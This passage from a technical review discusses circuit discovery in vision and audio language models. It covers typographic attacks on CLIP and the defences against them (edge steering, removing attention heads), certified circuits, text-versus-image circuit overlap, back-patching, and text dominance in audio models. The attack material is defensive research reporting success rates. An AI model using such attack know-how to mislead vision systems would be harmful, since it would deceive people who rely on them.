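Żukowska and colleagues report their results at the strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so the size of the drop is partly built in. The experiment measures how much accuracy the model loses on clean pictures at that strength. The loss is a little over one percentage point for large or small words in the picture, but seven points for words along the border, which suggests that the direction for border text also contains information the model needs for ordinary recognition. The averages cover only the 13 effective attack words among 29 candidates. As a large word, "orange" fooled the model 56.5% of the time, while "projectile" never did.

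The control experiment is better evidence that the search found the right edges. Steering along the same number of random edges reduced attack success much less. When Żukowska and colleagues steered only along edges outside the circuit, attack success didn't fall until the model's general performance was deteriorating badly, and in some settings attack success rose.

The contrast between circuits and random edges was weaker in another test. The RoCOCO benchmark adds words for dangerous objects to captions and counts how often a model matches the altered captions to harmless pictures. Steering with circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this rate from 11.7% to about 5.2% on average, while steering with random edges lowered it to about 9.0%. Roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore came from disturbing the model, regardless of which edges were chosen.

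### Removing whole attention heads

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) defends CLIP against the same attacks by switching off a few attention heads. It focuses on the class token, an extra position that collects information from all the patches and supplies the final vector for the picture. A word in the picture can mislead the classifier once information about it reaches this token.

To find the responsible heads, the researchers added text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to image patches went to the patches with text. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to patches, including 0.3 to those with text, its score for that picture is 0.5. They went through the heads from the highest score down, removing each one if doing so made the model more accurate on attacked pictures. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary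 pictures had fallen by 1%, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. They removed a head by setting its contribution to the class token to zero and leaving its output at the patches unchanged.

For the smallest model, this selected 8 of 144 heads. Its accuracy on attacked pictures from 100 ImageNet classes rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and the largest gain among the five models was 22.1 percentage points. When Hufe and colleagues directly changed the selected heads so that the class token attended more to itself and less to the patches, attacks became weaker. The opposite change made them stronger. This is good evidence that the heads transmit the word, but it doesn't show that they are enough to read a word, so the selected set is a circuit only in a looser sense than Vi-CD's.

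The heads also have legitimate uses, since removing them lowered the models' accuracy at recognising printed words by 8 to 30 percentage points. Finding the text with separate software and blurring it before the picture reaches CLIP was a simpler defence, and it worked better in all five models. But the blurring has to be repeated for every picture, and researchers learn nothing from it about how the model reads.

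The two studies' results seem to place reading in different layers. Hufe and colleagues found heads with unusually high scores only in the second half of the smallest model, where information about the word also becomes much easier to recover from the class token. Żukowska and colleagues could block attacks by steering only early layers. Both could be right if the model first processes the letters at the patches and later copies the result to the class token. Vi-CD steers at the patches too, so it could stop the word before it reaches the heads that copy it.

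Many vision-language models pass the patch vectors to the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that the word could then reach the decoder without going through the class token. A defence that works when CLIP is used alone may therefore do little in a larger model that uses CLIP as its encoder.

### Different samples, different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search 20 times for each class, with a different sample of 128 pictures each time. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for the same class scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 edges share about 165, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 20. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class, apparently counting only edges found in at least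 one run.

They interpret the remaining differences as redundancy. On this view, the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognise a zebra, and each search finds one of them. They suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits rather than a single correct one.

Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though. The order of the search determines which of two interchangeable routes survives, so a fixed order would always keep the same one. The choice probably varies because the sample of pictures does. The overlap between circuits rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the sample from 8 pictures to 128, which would be expected if many edges lie close to the threshold and small samples push them to one side or the other. Keeping or removing one edge can also affect later decisions, because each test depends on the edges already removed.

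Edges from attention heads were the least stable in both models, but this doesn't show whether the edges that vary are alternative routes or noise. With 144 heads, some may be able to replace others, but each may also have an effect so small that noise decides whether it stays. A direct test would remove from the full model the edges found only in one run, then those found only in another, then both sets together. If they are alternative routes, removing both sets should do much more damage than removing either one. If they are noise, even removing both should do little damage.

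Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat the variation as a fault and filter it out. They take a set of example pictures, delete each one with probability $p$, and run a circuit search on what is left. After 1,000 repetitions, they keep only the components that the search selects with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. They leave out any component with a less consistent record. The components they keep are then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay in the circuit after up to

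$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the original set, where a change adds, deletes or replaces one picture. Their usual settings for vision, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, give 1.17, which rounds down to one change in a set of 50 pictures. Stronger guarantees need more deletion and therefore more data. A guarantee against 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the pictures each time, which would usually leave one or none out of 50.

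The reported accuracy gains need careful interpretation, because circuits that score far above their own network aren't reproducing its behaviour. In ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier, the complete network scored 78% on ImageNet, while ordinary channel circuits scored 83% and certified ones 95%, with about half as many channels as the ordinary circuits. On pictures selected to fool classifiers, the network scored 7% and the certified circuits 94%. As in the main test of Vi-CD, each circuit is tested only on its own class, so favouring that class raises its score. The certified circuits even scored 98% on a dataset whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, presumably because the expected answer there is the class a model tends to choose by mistake.

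For the transformer ViT-B/16, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two points. Anani and colleagues certified channels in their vision models and certified edges only in GPT-2 small. A component can be guaranteed stable without being relevant. Their method drops channels that respond to wrists from the circuit for digital watches, since wrists probably don't appear in every picture. But if every picture of a zebra included grass, a channel for grass could be certified as part of the zebra circuit.

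Certification could still help separate redundancy from noise in Vi-CD's results. If two routes are interchangeable and each appears in half the searches, neither will reach the threshold, and the certified circuit should fail because it lacks both. If the unstable edges are only noise, the circuit should work as well without them. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the indirect-object task had 58% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were just as accurate on new prompts, which suggests the missing edges weren't needed there. However, EAP-IG ranks edges by fixed scores, so it may not alternate between routes as a sequential search can.

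Repeating the experiment with Vi-CD would take about two million patched runs for a single class, at 2,000 runs for each of 1,000 searches. Anani and colleagues cut the time for 1,000 searches in ResNet-101 from about 17 minutes to 2.4 seconds by calculating each picture's scores once and reusing them. Vi-CD can't reuse scores this way because the effect of an edge depends on which others have already been removed.

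## Comparing the circuits for text and for images

The decoder of a vision-language model can often do the same task on a picture and on a written description of it, and it usually does better on the description. A single circuit may handle both versions but get poorer information from the picture, or the decoder may have a separate, weaker circuit for pictures. Nikankin and colleagues investigated this by finding a text circuit and an image circuit for each of five tasks and comparing the two. They had few earlier circuits to build on, as *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) had still described extracting task-specific circuits from such models as an open problem.

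### Five tasks in two forms

In the counting task, the model receives either a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of objects, and must say how many are of one kind. The arithmetic task presents a calculation as text or as an image. In the spatial task, the model must identify, for example, the colour of the third object from the left. In the factual recall task, it receives the name or photograph of a person or landmark, and must give the person's sport or instrument or the landmark's country. In the last task, it must say whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

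The three models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen2-VL-7B's decoder began as a text-only language model, while Gemma-3-12B's was trained on images from the start. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on text, then on images.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Spatial order | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
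| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

Text is ahead in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and the average gap across all 15 is 12.7 percentage points. However, the text and image versions of a task don't contain exactly the same information. In the spatial task, the written scenes leave out the objects' shapes because words like "sphere" take up varying numbers of tokens. In the sentiment task, they all stop after 20 tokens, sometimes in mid-sentence, so a picture may show something that the text leaves out.

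For each version, Nikankin and colleagues used 75% of the prompts to score attention heads and MLP neurons at every position with AP-IG. They kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80% on the other 25%. In the arithmetic task, they scored only the first token of the answer. These models split numbers into digits, so the arithmetic circuits cover only the answer's first digit.

### Why the image circuits are larger

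According to the paper, text circuits contain 7% of the nodes on average and image circuits 15%. The sizes listed in its appendix average about 5% and 13%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is about eight percentage points either way.

Nikankin and colleagues say they expected this, because a picture has more tokens and its circuit needs more position-specific nodes to cover them. That explains a larger number of nodes but doesn't by itself explain a larger percentage, because every extra position also adds nodes to the full model. Suppose a decoder has 100,000 nodes per position. A text prompt of 30 tokens then has 3 million nodes, and a 5% circuit contains 150,000 of them. An image prompt of 276 tokens has 27.6 million, and a 13% circuit contains about 3.6 million. The image circuit is about 24 times as large, with a factor of 9.2 coming from the token count and a factor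 of 2.6 from the higher percentage.

Some of that remainder may come from the way circuit sizes were chosen. Seven of the 15 image circuits contain exactly 20% of the nodes and none falls between 10% and 20%, although the paper describes a search in steps of one percentage point. If the steps were coarser in that range, some image circuits are larger than they needed to be. Two of the seven have a faithfulness above 92%, well past the target. Noisy scores would also enlarge a circuit, because they can rank important nodes too low, so that more nodes must be added to include them. The image scores for the counting task may be noisier because it had only a quarter as many pictures as text prompts. The decoder may also really do more work at each image position than at each word.

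### Matching a sentence with a picture

A node is a component at a particular position, so comparing two circuits requires deciding which positions in one correspond to which in the other. Nikankin and colleagues divide each prompt into data, query and generation positions, where the data is either the image or its written description. Cho and colleagues use the same division for speech.

The question is worded almost identically in both versions ("How many 'tree' are in the sequence?" and "How many 'tree' are in the image?"), so its positions are easy to match. The generation position is also easy to match because it is a single token in each. The data positions can't be matched this way, since the word "tree" in a list doesn't correspond to any one patch in a picture of two trees. For these, the researchers ignore position and compare only which heads and neurons the circuits use.

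Image prompts also contain special tokens that text prompts lack. The researchers therefore convert the text circuit to image positions and measure the overlap, then do the reverse and average the two results. They also calculate the overlap separately for heads and neurons before averaging, because there are far more neurons, which would otherwise dominate the score.

### Measuring the overlap

The measure is intersection over union (IoU), another name for the Jaccard similarity used to compare circuits in vision encoders, here applied to nodes instead of edges. Large circuits share some nodes by chance, so the researchers also measure the IoU of two random circuits of the same sizes and calculate

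$$\mathrm{NIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}.$$

A normalised score of 0 means the circuits overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they are identical. Suppose there are 1,000 possible nodes, and two circuits of 100 nodes each share 30. Their IoU is 30/170, or 0.176. Two random circuits of the same size would share about 10 nodes, for an IoU of 10/190, or 0.053. The normalised score is therefore (0.176 − 0.053)/(1 − 0.053) = 0.13, even though each circuit shares 30% of its nodes with the other.

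Across the models and tasks, the normalised overlap between the text and image circuits was close to zero at data positions and averaged 12% at query positions and 38% at the generation position. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use relatively separate circuits for text and images, even at the positions where they process the same question.

The normalisation corrects for chance overlap but not for differences in circuit size. If the text circuit had 50 of the 1,000 nodes, the image circuit had 130, and all 50 text nodes were among the 130, the score would be only 36%. These sizes match the overall averages of 5% and 13%, though the sizes at the generation position may differ. Even so, a score of 38% there is compatible with the image circuit containing much more than 38% of the text circuit's nodes.

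The score at data positions is even harder to interpret. When the comparison ignores position, a neuron presumably belongs to the image circuit if it matters at any one of hundreds of image positions, which may be true of most neurons. Suppose the image circuit used 950 of 1,000 components somewhere in the image and the text circuit used 300, all of them among the 950. Random circuits of those sizes would overlap almost as much, so the normalised score would be 0.03. With an image circuit that large, the score would almost certainly be near zero, however similar the two circuits were.

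The comparison with random circuits also doesn't show how much two circuits normally overlap. In text-only models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that neuron-level circuits for different tasks have a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.19, apart from one closely related pair. Circuits made of larger components overlap far more, by 0.62 to 1.00 in Gemma 2 models with EAP-IG. Low overlap between sets of neurons is therefore common even without images, and it can also occur between variants of a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests 136 pairs of variants of the same text task and finds that a circuit found on one variant often fails on the other. Part of the difference between the text and image circuits could thus come from any change in how the task is presented.

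Published overlap figures range widely because they measure different things. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that counting in pictures and counting in text rely on attention heads that don't overlap in 73.58% of cases, and infers that they share no circuit. But accuracy on pictures collapsed above five objects and was close to zero at 15, so some of these comparisons may be between a working circuit and a failing one. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) finds more overlap. Of the 6,312 neurons that reasoning problems activated in Qwen2.5-VL-7B or the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. But this study compares two related models rather than two versions of a task, and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

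### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two circuits can have different components and still do the same work. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged parts between them. They built a text circuit with its own data and generation parts but the query part from the image circuit, and measured its faithfulness on text prompts. They then did the reverse on image prompts and averaged the results:

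$$\frac{1}{2}\left[F\!\left(c_L^D \cup c_{V \to L}^Q \cup c_L^G,\, T_L\right) + F\!\left(c_V^D \cup c_{L \to V}^Q \cup c_V^G,\, T_V\right)\right]$$

Here $L$ stands for text and $V$ for images, $D$, $Q$ and $G$ are the data, query and generation parts, $T$ is the set of prompts, and an arrow marks a part that the researchers have converted to the other version's positions. They rescale the result so that a score of 1 means the circuit is as faithful as the original, and 0 means it is as faithful as a circuit with a random part of the same size in place of the borrowed one. For example, if faithfulness is 0.83 with the original query part, 0.25 with a random one and 0.75 with the borrowed one, the score is (0.75 − 0.25)/(0.83 − 0.25) = 0.86.

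Swapping the query parts or the generation parts made little difference, while swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to about the random level. Since the query parts share so few nodes, the researchers infer that different components do similar work there. They conclude that the main difference between text and images is in how the data is processed.

The swap test also gives a reason to doubt that the query circuits are truly separate. Every component runs on every prompt, and the circuit only specifies which ones keep their original values during the test. If the image circuit's query part works on a text prompt, its components must carry enough of the right information when the model reads text. The search may have left them out of the text circuit only because others scored slightly higher. The two circuits would then be different selections from a larger pool of components that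 can do the same task, much as backup heads in GPT-2 small can take over from the name movers.

Another explanation is that the few shared nodes account for most of the circuits' performance. In the earlier example, two circuits with a normalised overlap of 13% shared 30 of their 100 nodes. If those 30 are the most important, the borrowed part would work well whatever the other 70 do. To check, researchers could repeat the swap with only the nodes that the two circuits don't share. If faithfulness stayed high, different components would be performing the same function.

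In the data swap, image and text positions don't match, so the researchers had to treat each borrowed component as active at every data position. A head that the text circuit uses at one word becomes active across the whole picture, and the swap discards any information in the original circuit about where that head matters. The random circuits have the same restriction, but a low score could still partly reflect the loss of position.

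Separate evidence suggests that text and images share some later processing. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) studied task vectors, which are a model's internal representations of the task it has to do. They took a vector from a prompt that defined a task in one modality and inserted it while the model processed an input in the other, and the model carried out the task. Vectors from the original language model also worked in the vision-language model built on it. This is consistent with the query parts being interchangeable, since the question specifies the task. It is weaker evidence about the data parts, because a shared representation of "name the country" doesn't require a shared way of recognising the landmark.

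### Back-patching image tokens

If the difference lies at the data positions, changing the values there might improve accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between each image token and the tokens of the matching text, kept the highest score for each image token, and averaged these scores over the picture. The average rose towards the later layers. By then, the model had already moved much of the information to the question and answer positions, so the researchers suspected that the image values became more text-like too late to be useful.

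They therefore used back-patching. They first ran the model normally on a prompt and stored the values at all image positions in one, three or five neighbouring later layers. In a second run on the same prompt, they inserted those values into the same number of earlier layers. For counting in Gemma, the best setting moved values from around layer 36 to around layer 5. The layers after the insertion point then processed the picture again, starting from values that had already gone through most of the decoder.

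Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which the researchers describe as closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment made up about a quarter of the total gain across all 15 combinations of model and task, and without it the average would be about 3.7 points. Pixtral also gained 4.0 points on spatial order, where it was already better with images than with text, so some of the improvement did not help close the gap.

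The choice of layers makes the average harder to trust. For each model and task, the researchers tried many combinations of layers, up to 585 in a 28-layer model such as Qwen2-VL-7B, and reported the best result. The appendix mentions no separate prompts for choosing the layers, and the 75/25 split applies to finding and testing circuits. If the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best setting and to measure its gain, some of that gain will be luck. Qwen's 2.1-point improvement on sentiment amounts to about five of 245 pictures, and its 0.3-point improvement on factual recall to about four of 1,265.

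The best settings also don't fit the search the paper describes, which takes values from the second half of the layers and inserts them into the first half. For Qwen, one of these settings takes values from layer 11 and another inserts them at layer 15. Layer 11 can't be in the second half if layer 15 is in the first, so the actual search must have been wider.

A larger test gives better evidence that back-patching helps. On 3,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard dataset, accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Qwen, 4.0 for Pixtral and 4.6 for Gemma. Even the smallest gain, about 96 questions, is hard to attribute to chance, although the researchers seem to have searched for the best settings on these questions too.

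Back-patching might also help just because it gives the model more layers of computation. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the text prompts, whose values are text-like from the start. The gains were smaller for text in about 79% of cases, and the researchers conclude that the text-like values matter more than the extra computation. But text often had little room to improve. Qwen answered 99.2% of written arithmetic questions correctly, so it could gain at most 0.8 points, compared with 32.4 points on images. A fairer control would use text prompts hard enough to bring accuracy down to the level for images.

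Back-patching appears to work only under certain conditions. In factual recall, Qwen and Gemma gained almost nothing on images, and the text control did better at more than half of the layer settings. The researchers suggest that recognising a person or landmark may also require better processing at the query positions. When they repeated the patch up to ten times, accuracy fell after the first round for all but one combination of model and task. They attribute the decline to values that increasingly differ from those the earlier layers received during training.

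### How image information reaches the answer

Comparing circuits by position assumes that the positions have similar roles in every task. Earlier studies of how image information moves through the decoder disagree about this, partly because they used different interventions.

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, traced how LLaVA answers factual questions about pictures. Adding noise to all 576 image tokens did so much damage that restoring a few layers could not repair it, so they altered the question instead. With a picture of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" in a question about which city the building is in, then copied values from the original run into the altered one. Copying had the largest effects in MLP layers 1 to 4 of LLaVA, and in layers 4 to 7 of the related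 text model Vicuna when it answered a written version of the questions.

This suggests that the model retrieves facts earlier when they concern a picture. But the intervention changes only the words, so the early layers may matter for interpreting the phrase "this building" rather than for reading the image. Basu and colleagues also found that the last 36 or so image tokens pass the most information to that phrase. In LLaVA's 24 × 24 grid, those tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the picture, which is probably not where the important object usually is. The encoder may use these positions to store information about the whole picture. Basu and colleagues measured attention but did not remove these tokens to see whether the answer changed.

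*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) blocked attention between groups of positions while InternVL2-76B described 80 photographs. Each new description was scored from 0 to 1 by how well its objects matched those in the original. Blocking only late layers hardly affected the model, but the score was still about 0.8 because the language model used for scoring could not always determine whether two objects were the same. When the generated words could not attend to the image at all, the score was 0.4. When the query positions could not attend to the image, it fell to zero. The instruction "describe the image" contains no visual detail, so its tokens must have picked up a summary of the picture. The paper found that most of this transfer takes place in about a quarter of the layers, near the middle of the model, while the generated words take finer details directly from the image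 tokens.

Blocking a route shows whether the model can manage without it, which may differ from whether the model normally uses it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, separated the two questions by combining patching with blocked attention. They ran their main model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on two pictures with the same question but different answers, then copied the values at the text positions in every layer from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the copied values, the model gets its information about the picture through the text positions. If the answer still matches the second run's own picture, the last token must be getting that information directly from the image tokens. For many of the photographs, the second picture was a mirror image of the first, which reverses left and right but keeps the same objects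 and background.

| Task | Pictures | Answers that followed the copied text values (%) | Accuracy change, image-to-text attention blocked (points) | Accuracy change, image-to-last-token attention blocked (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognising an object | Drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognising an object | Photographs | 3.3 | −2.7 | +1.4 |
| Relating two objects | Drawn shapes | 98.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
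| Relating two objects | Photographs | 91.4 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Locating an object | Drawn shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locating an object | Photographs | 89.9 | −18.3 | +3.6 |

The patching results show that when the model recognises objects, the last token takes information directly from the image. Blocking that route did not impair recognition because the text positions also held a usable copy of the information. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise and inserted text values from a run on the original picture, the model still recognised 81.9% of the objects in photographs and all of the drawn shapes. A study that only blocked attention would conclude that the direct route was unimportant, even though the model normally uses it.

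When the task was to locate an object, the route also depended on the type of picture. The model used information from drawn shapes directly, but information from photographs passed through the text positions first, perhaps because photographs contain other objects and the model has to find the right one. Listing the possible answers in a recognition question also sent more of the information through the text positions, but rephrasing the question without changing the task did not. The researchers found similar patterns in other models, but they patched whole groups of positions and did not identify the heads or neurons involved.

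These results make the average overlap of 12% at the query positions harder to interpret. The sentiment question lists its three possible answers and the spatial question requires comparing objects, so the query positions may carry much of the image information in both tasks. In factual recall, the last token may get more of that information directly from the image. The query part of an image circuit could therefore serve a different function in each task, which an average over the five tasks would hide.

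The model's design may also matter. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2025) compares models trained from scratch to produce both text and images with models adapted from existing ones. It reports that image-to-text communication is localised in the models trained from scratch. Nikankin and colleagues tested only models that produce text, not images.

### Image training changes the text circuit

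A text circuit found in a vision-language model may not be the one its language model had before it learned to process images. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on written puzzles such as "red circle, green triangle; the circle is item A, the triangle is item B; which item is red?" It solved puzzles with up to eight objects perfectly, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. The researchers then trained it on puzzles with pictures of the shapes, and after that on a mix of picture and text puzzles, still with no more than eight objects. Its accuracy on the longer text puzzles rose to 69.5%.

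Patching between pairs of puzzles showed that the text-only model had relied on order. If red came first in the list, it chose the first item. A shape's position in a picture doesn't reliably correspond to a place in a list, so this shortcut stopped working during image training, and the model learned to match colours with shapes and shapes with items. It kept this method when it returned to text. Longer inputs might explain some of the gain, since adding meaningless tokens to the text puzzles raised the text-only model's score to 57.5%. But the image-trained model reached 83.6% with the same tokens, so image training had an additional effect.

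Large models show a similar but less consistent change. Buzeta and colleagues measured how much models relied on matching content relative to order. This ratio rose from 1.82 in Qwen3 to 2.46 in Qwen3-VL, but only from 1.22 to 1.28 between the corresponding Qwen2.5 models. The models in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training, so images may not account for the whole change.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) also finds traces of image training in how models process text. In nine of ten model configurations, intervening on a "vision-language axis" in the model's internal values harmed text tasks involving spatial imagery more than those involving symbol manipulation. The most sensitive layers tended to be where visual information enters the language model. They were early in some designs, such as layers 3 to 8 of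 Qwen3-VL, and late in others, such as layer 27 of Liquid.

Image training may therefore have already changed the text circuits that Nikankin and colleagues compared with image circuits. Qwen2-VL's decoder began as a text-only model, so researchers could find the circuit for the same text prompts before and after image training and compare both with the image circuit. That would show whether image training made the text and image circuits more or less similar.

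## Circuits for speech and sound

Speech is easier to compare with text than images are, because a recording and its transcript contain the same words. If a model uses different components to process the two, a difference in content is unlikely to be the reason. Cho and colleagues looked for such differences in components in Qwen2-Audio-7B and a version of Ultravox built on Llama 3.1 8B. They wanted to explain text dominance, the tendency of audio language models to answer from written text when a recording contradicts it.

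### When a transcript contradicts the recording

In the conflict prompts, the model receives a recording and a transcript that disagree about one fact, such as whether open or closed stations appear in normal font, and chooses between two answers, one from each input. Neither answer is right, so "audio accuracy" is just the share of prompts on which the model chooses the recording's answer. At 0.5, the model follows the two inputs equally often.

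In Qwen, text dominance depends on the order of the inputs. Across eight languages, the model followed the transcript on an average of about 70% of prompts when the transcript came second, but only 47% to 50% when it came first. In English, it followed the transcript on 43% of transcript-first prompts, so it leaned towards the recording. Qwen therefore seems biased towards both text and whichever input comes last. Ultravox followed the transcript on 56% to 66% of prompts, regardless of order.

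Both models answered most questions correctly when the recording and transcript agreed, but this doesn't show that they understood the speech, because the transcript alone would have been enough. Removing the text circuit gives better evidence, but researchers have to find that circuit first.

### The text circuit and the audio circuit

Cho and colleagues searched for the text circuit with written pairs and the audio circuit with spoken pairs. They scored attention heads and MLP neurons with AP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. These circuits contained 20% of the components in Qwen and 10% in Ultravox. At the same size, audio circuits were generally less faithful than text circuits, and the researchers infer that the models spread speech processing over more components. As with images, the difference could also arise if the longer input makes the scores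 noisier.

The audio and text circuits appear to have been set to the same size within each model. If the audio circuit needed 20% of Qwen's components to reach the target and the text circuit needed fewer, the text circuit includes components it doesn't need, and removing the circuit removes those too.

At data positions, the normalised overlap between the text and speech circuits was about 0.01 in Qwen and above 0.40 in Ultravox. Researchers who studied only Qwen would have concluded that text and speech start out in separate circuits, and would have missed the considerable sharing in Ultravox. The overlap may be higher in Ultravox because its adapter produces vectors more like those of written words, but nobody has tested this.

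Both models had more overlap at later positions, with scores of 0.54 to 0.68 at the question and 0.66 to 0.89 at the position that produces the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found averages of only 0.12 and 0.38 at these positions for text and images. Some of the difference may come from the task. Cho and colleagues' models always answered with the letter A or B, so the last step, turning a choice into a letter, was the same for text and speech.

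In both models, the question and answer parts of the circuits were interchangeable, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness almost to the level of random circuits. This happened in Ultravox even though its data parts share many components, so a high overlap score did not mean that one part could replace the other. The shared components may be the less important ones, or they may matter at different moments in a recording and at different words in a sentence.

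### Suppression or competition

Cho and colleagues then removed the text circuit, the audio circuit, or both while the models processed conflicting English prompts. To remove a circuit, they replaced its values with averages, at the transcript's positions for the text circuit and at the recording's positions for the audio circuit. The table gives the resulting audio accuracy.

| Model and conflict | Nothing removed | Text circuit removed | Audio circuit removed | Both removed |
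|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, time | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ultravox, adjective | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Ultravox, negation | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Ultravox, number | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Ultravox, time | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

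Without the text circuit, both models mostly followed the recording, so they had processed the speech well enough to answer from it. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the text circuit "actively suppresses" the audio pathway, but the results don't establish this. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a model stopped following the transcript, it was counted as following the recording. Removing evidence for the transcript's answer therefore had to favour the recording's, whether or not the text circuit suppresses the audio pathway.

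In a case of competition, the recording might add 2 to the logit of its answer while the transcript adds 3 to the logit of the rival answer, so the model follows the transcript. Removing the text circuit changes the scores to 2 and 0, and the model follows the recording, although the recording's contribution hasn't changed. In a case of suppression, the recording would add 4 on its own, but the text circuit cuts this to 2. Removing the text circuit then gives scores of 4 and 0. The answer switches in both cases, so audio accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

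Adding a third answer option that neither input supports would distinguish the two explanations. Under competition, the recording's answer would lead the third option by 2 even after the text circuit is removed. Under suppression, removing the text circuit would increase that lead from 2 to 4. Researchers could also look for heads in the text circuit that lower the logit of the recording's answer, similar to the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower an answer's logit.

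The table gives only weak evidence of suppression but doesn't rule it out. For adjectives in Qwen, the audio circuit raises audio accuracy by 0.20 when the text circuit is present (from 0.13 to 0.33) and by 0.37 when it is absent (from 0.45 to 0.82). The effect is larger without the text circuit in all eight rows. But accuracy can't fall below 0, so an effect can look small when the model already follows the transcript almost every time. Log odds, the logarithm of accuracy divided by one minus accuracy, stretch the scale near its ends. On that scale, the two effects for adjectives in Qwen are 1.2 and 1.7, and the pattern reverses for numbers and times in Ultravox.

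Cho and colleagues also argue that the audio information remains intact when the recording and transcript conflict. When the recording comes first, this follows because a decoder's values at the audio positions can't depend on the transcript that comes after them. Any suppression would have to happen at later positions, where the model combines the two inputs.

Negation in Qwen is an exception. Removing the audio circuit should have lowered audio accuracy, but it rose from 0.40 to 0.45, a difference of about 12 prompts out of 248. The rise may be chance, but accuracy did not drop sharply as it did in the other seven rows, so the circuit apparently missed much of what Qwen uses to detect a spoken negation. Qwen also seems to be worse at negation in general. When recording and transcript agreed, it answered about 87% of English negation questions correctly, compared with about 95% for the other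 three kinds.

With both circuits removed, Qwen followed the two inputs about equally often, while Ultravox still favoured the transcript. Cho and colleagues attribute this remaining preference to components outside the circuits. Ultravox's circuits were half the size of Qwen's in percentage terms, so more of the model was left to pass on the transcript's content. Repeating the Ultravox test with 20% circuits would show whether the models differ in this preference.

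### Strengthening the recording

Cho and colleagues next tried back-patching at the audio positions instead of the image positions that Nikankin and colleagues used. Average audio accuracy over eight languages rose from 0.30 to 0.46 in Qwen and from 0.41 to 0.48 in Ultravox. They chose the layers using 50 prompts per task and language and measured the gain on 100 others, so lucky layer choices don't inflate these figures. Back-patching changed almost nothing when text and speech agreed.

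The gain depends heavily on choosing the layers separately for each language and kind of conflict. In Qwen, the best setting often copied values from layer 31 into one of the first few layers. But when the researchers always copied from layer 31 to layer 3, the average gain fell from 0.16 to 0.06, and audio accuracy on number conflicts dropped. With natural voices instead of synthetic ones, the gain was 0.13 in Qwen and only 0.02 in Ultravox.

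The sample of prompts matters as well. On English negation, Ultravox's baseline audio accuracy was 0.22 in the ablation experiment but about 0.51 in the back-patching experiment, so its text dominance on this task was strong in the first and absent in the second. The gap may arise because only the ablation prompts had matched lengths.

Back-patching also moved models past an even balance between text and audio. SALMONN, a third audio language model, rose from about 0.50 to 0.58, and the larger Qwen3-Omni rose from roughly 0.48 to 0.64 in English. The method seems to increase the recording's influence whether or not text was dominant.

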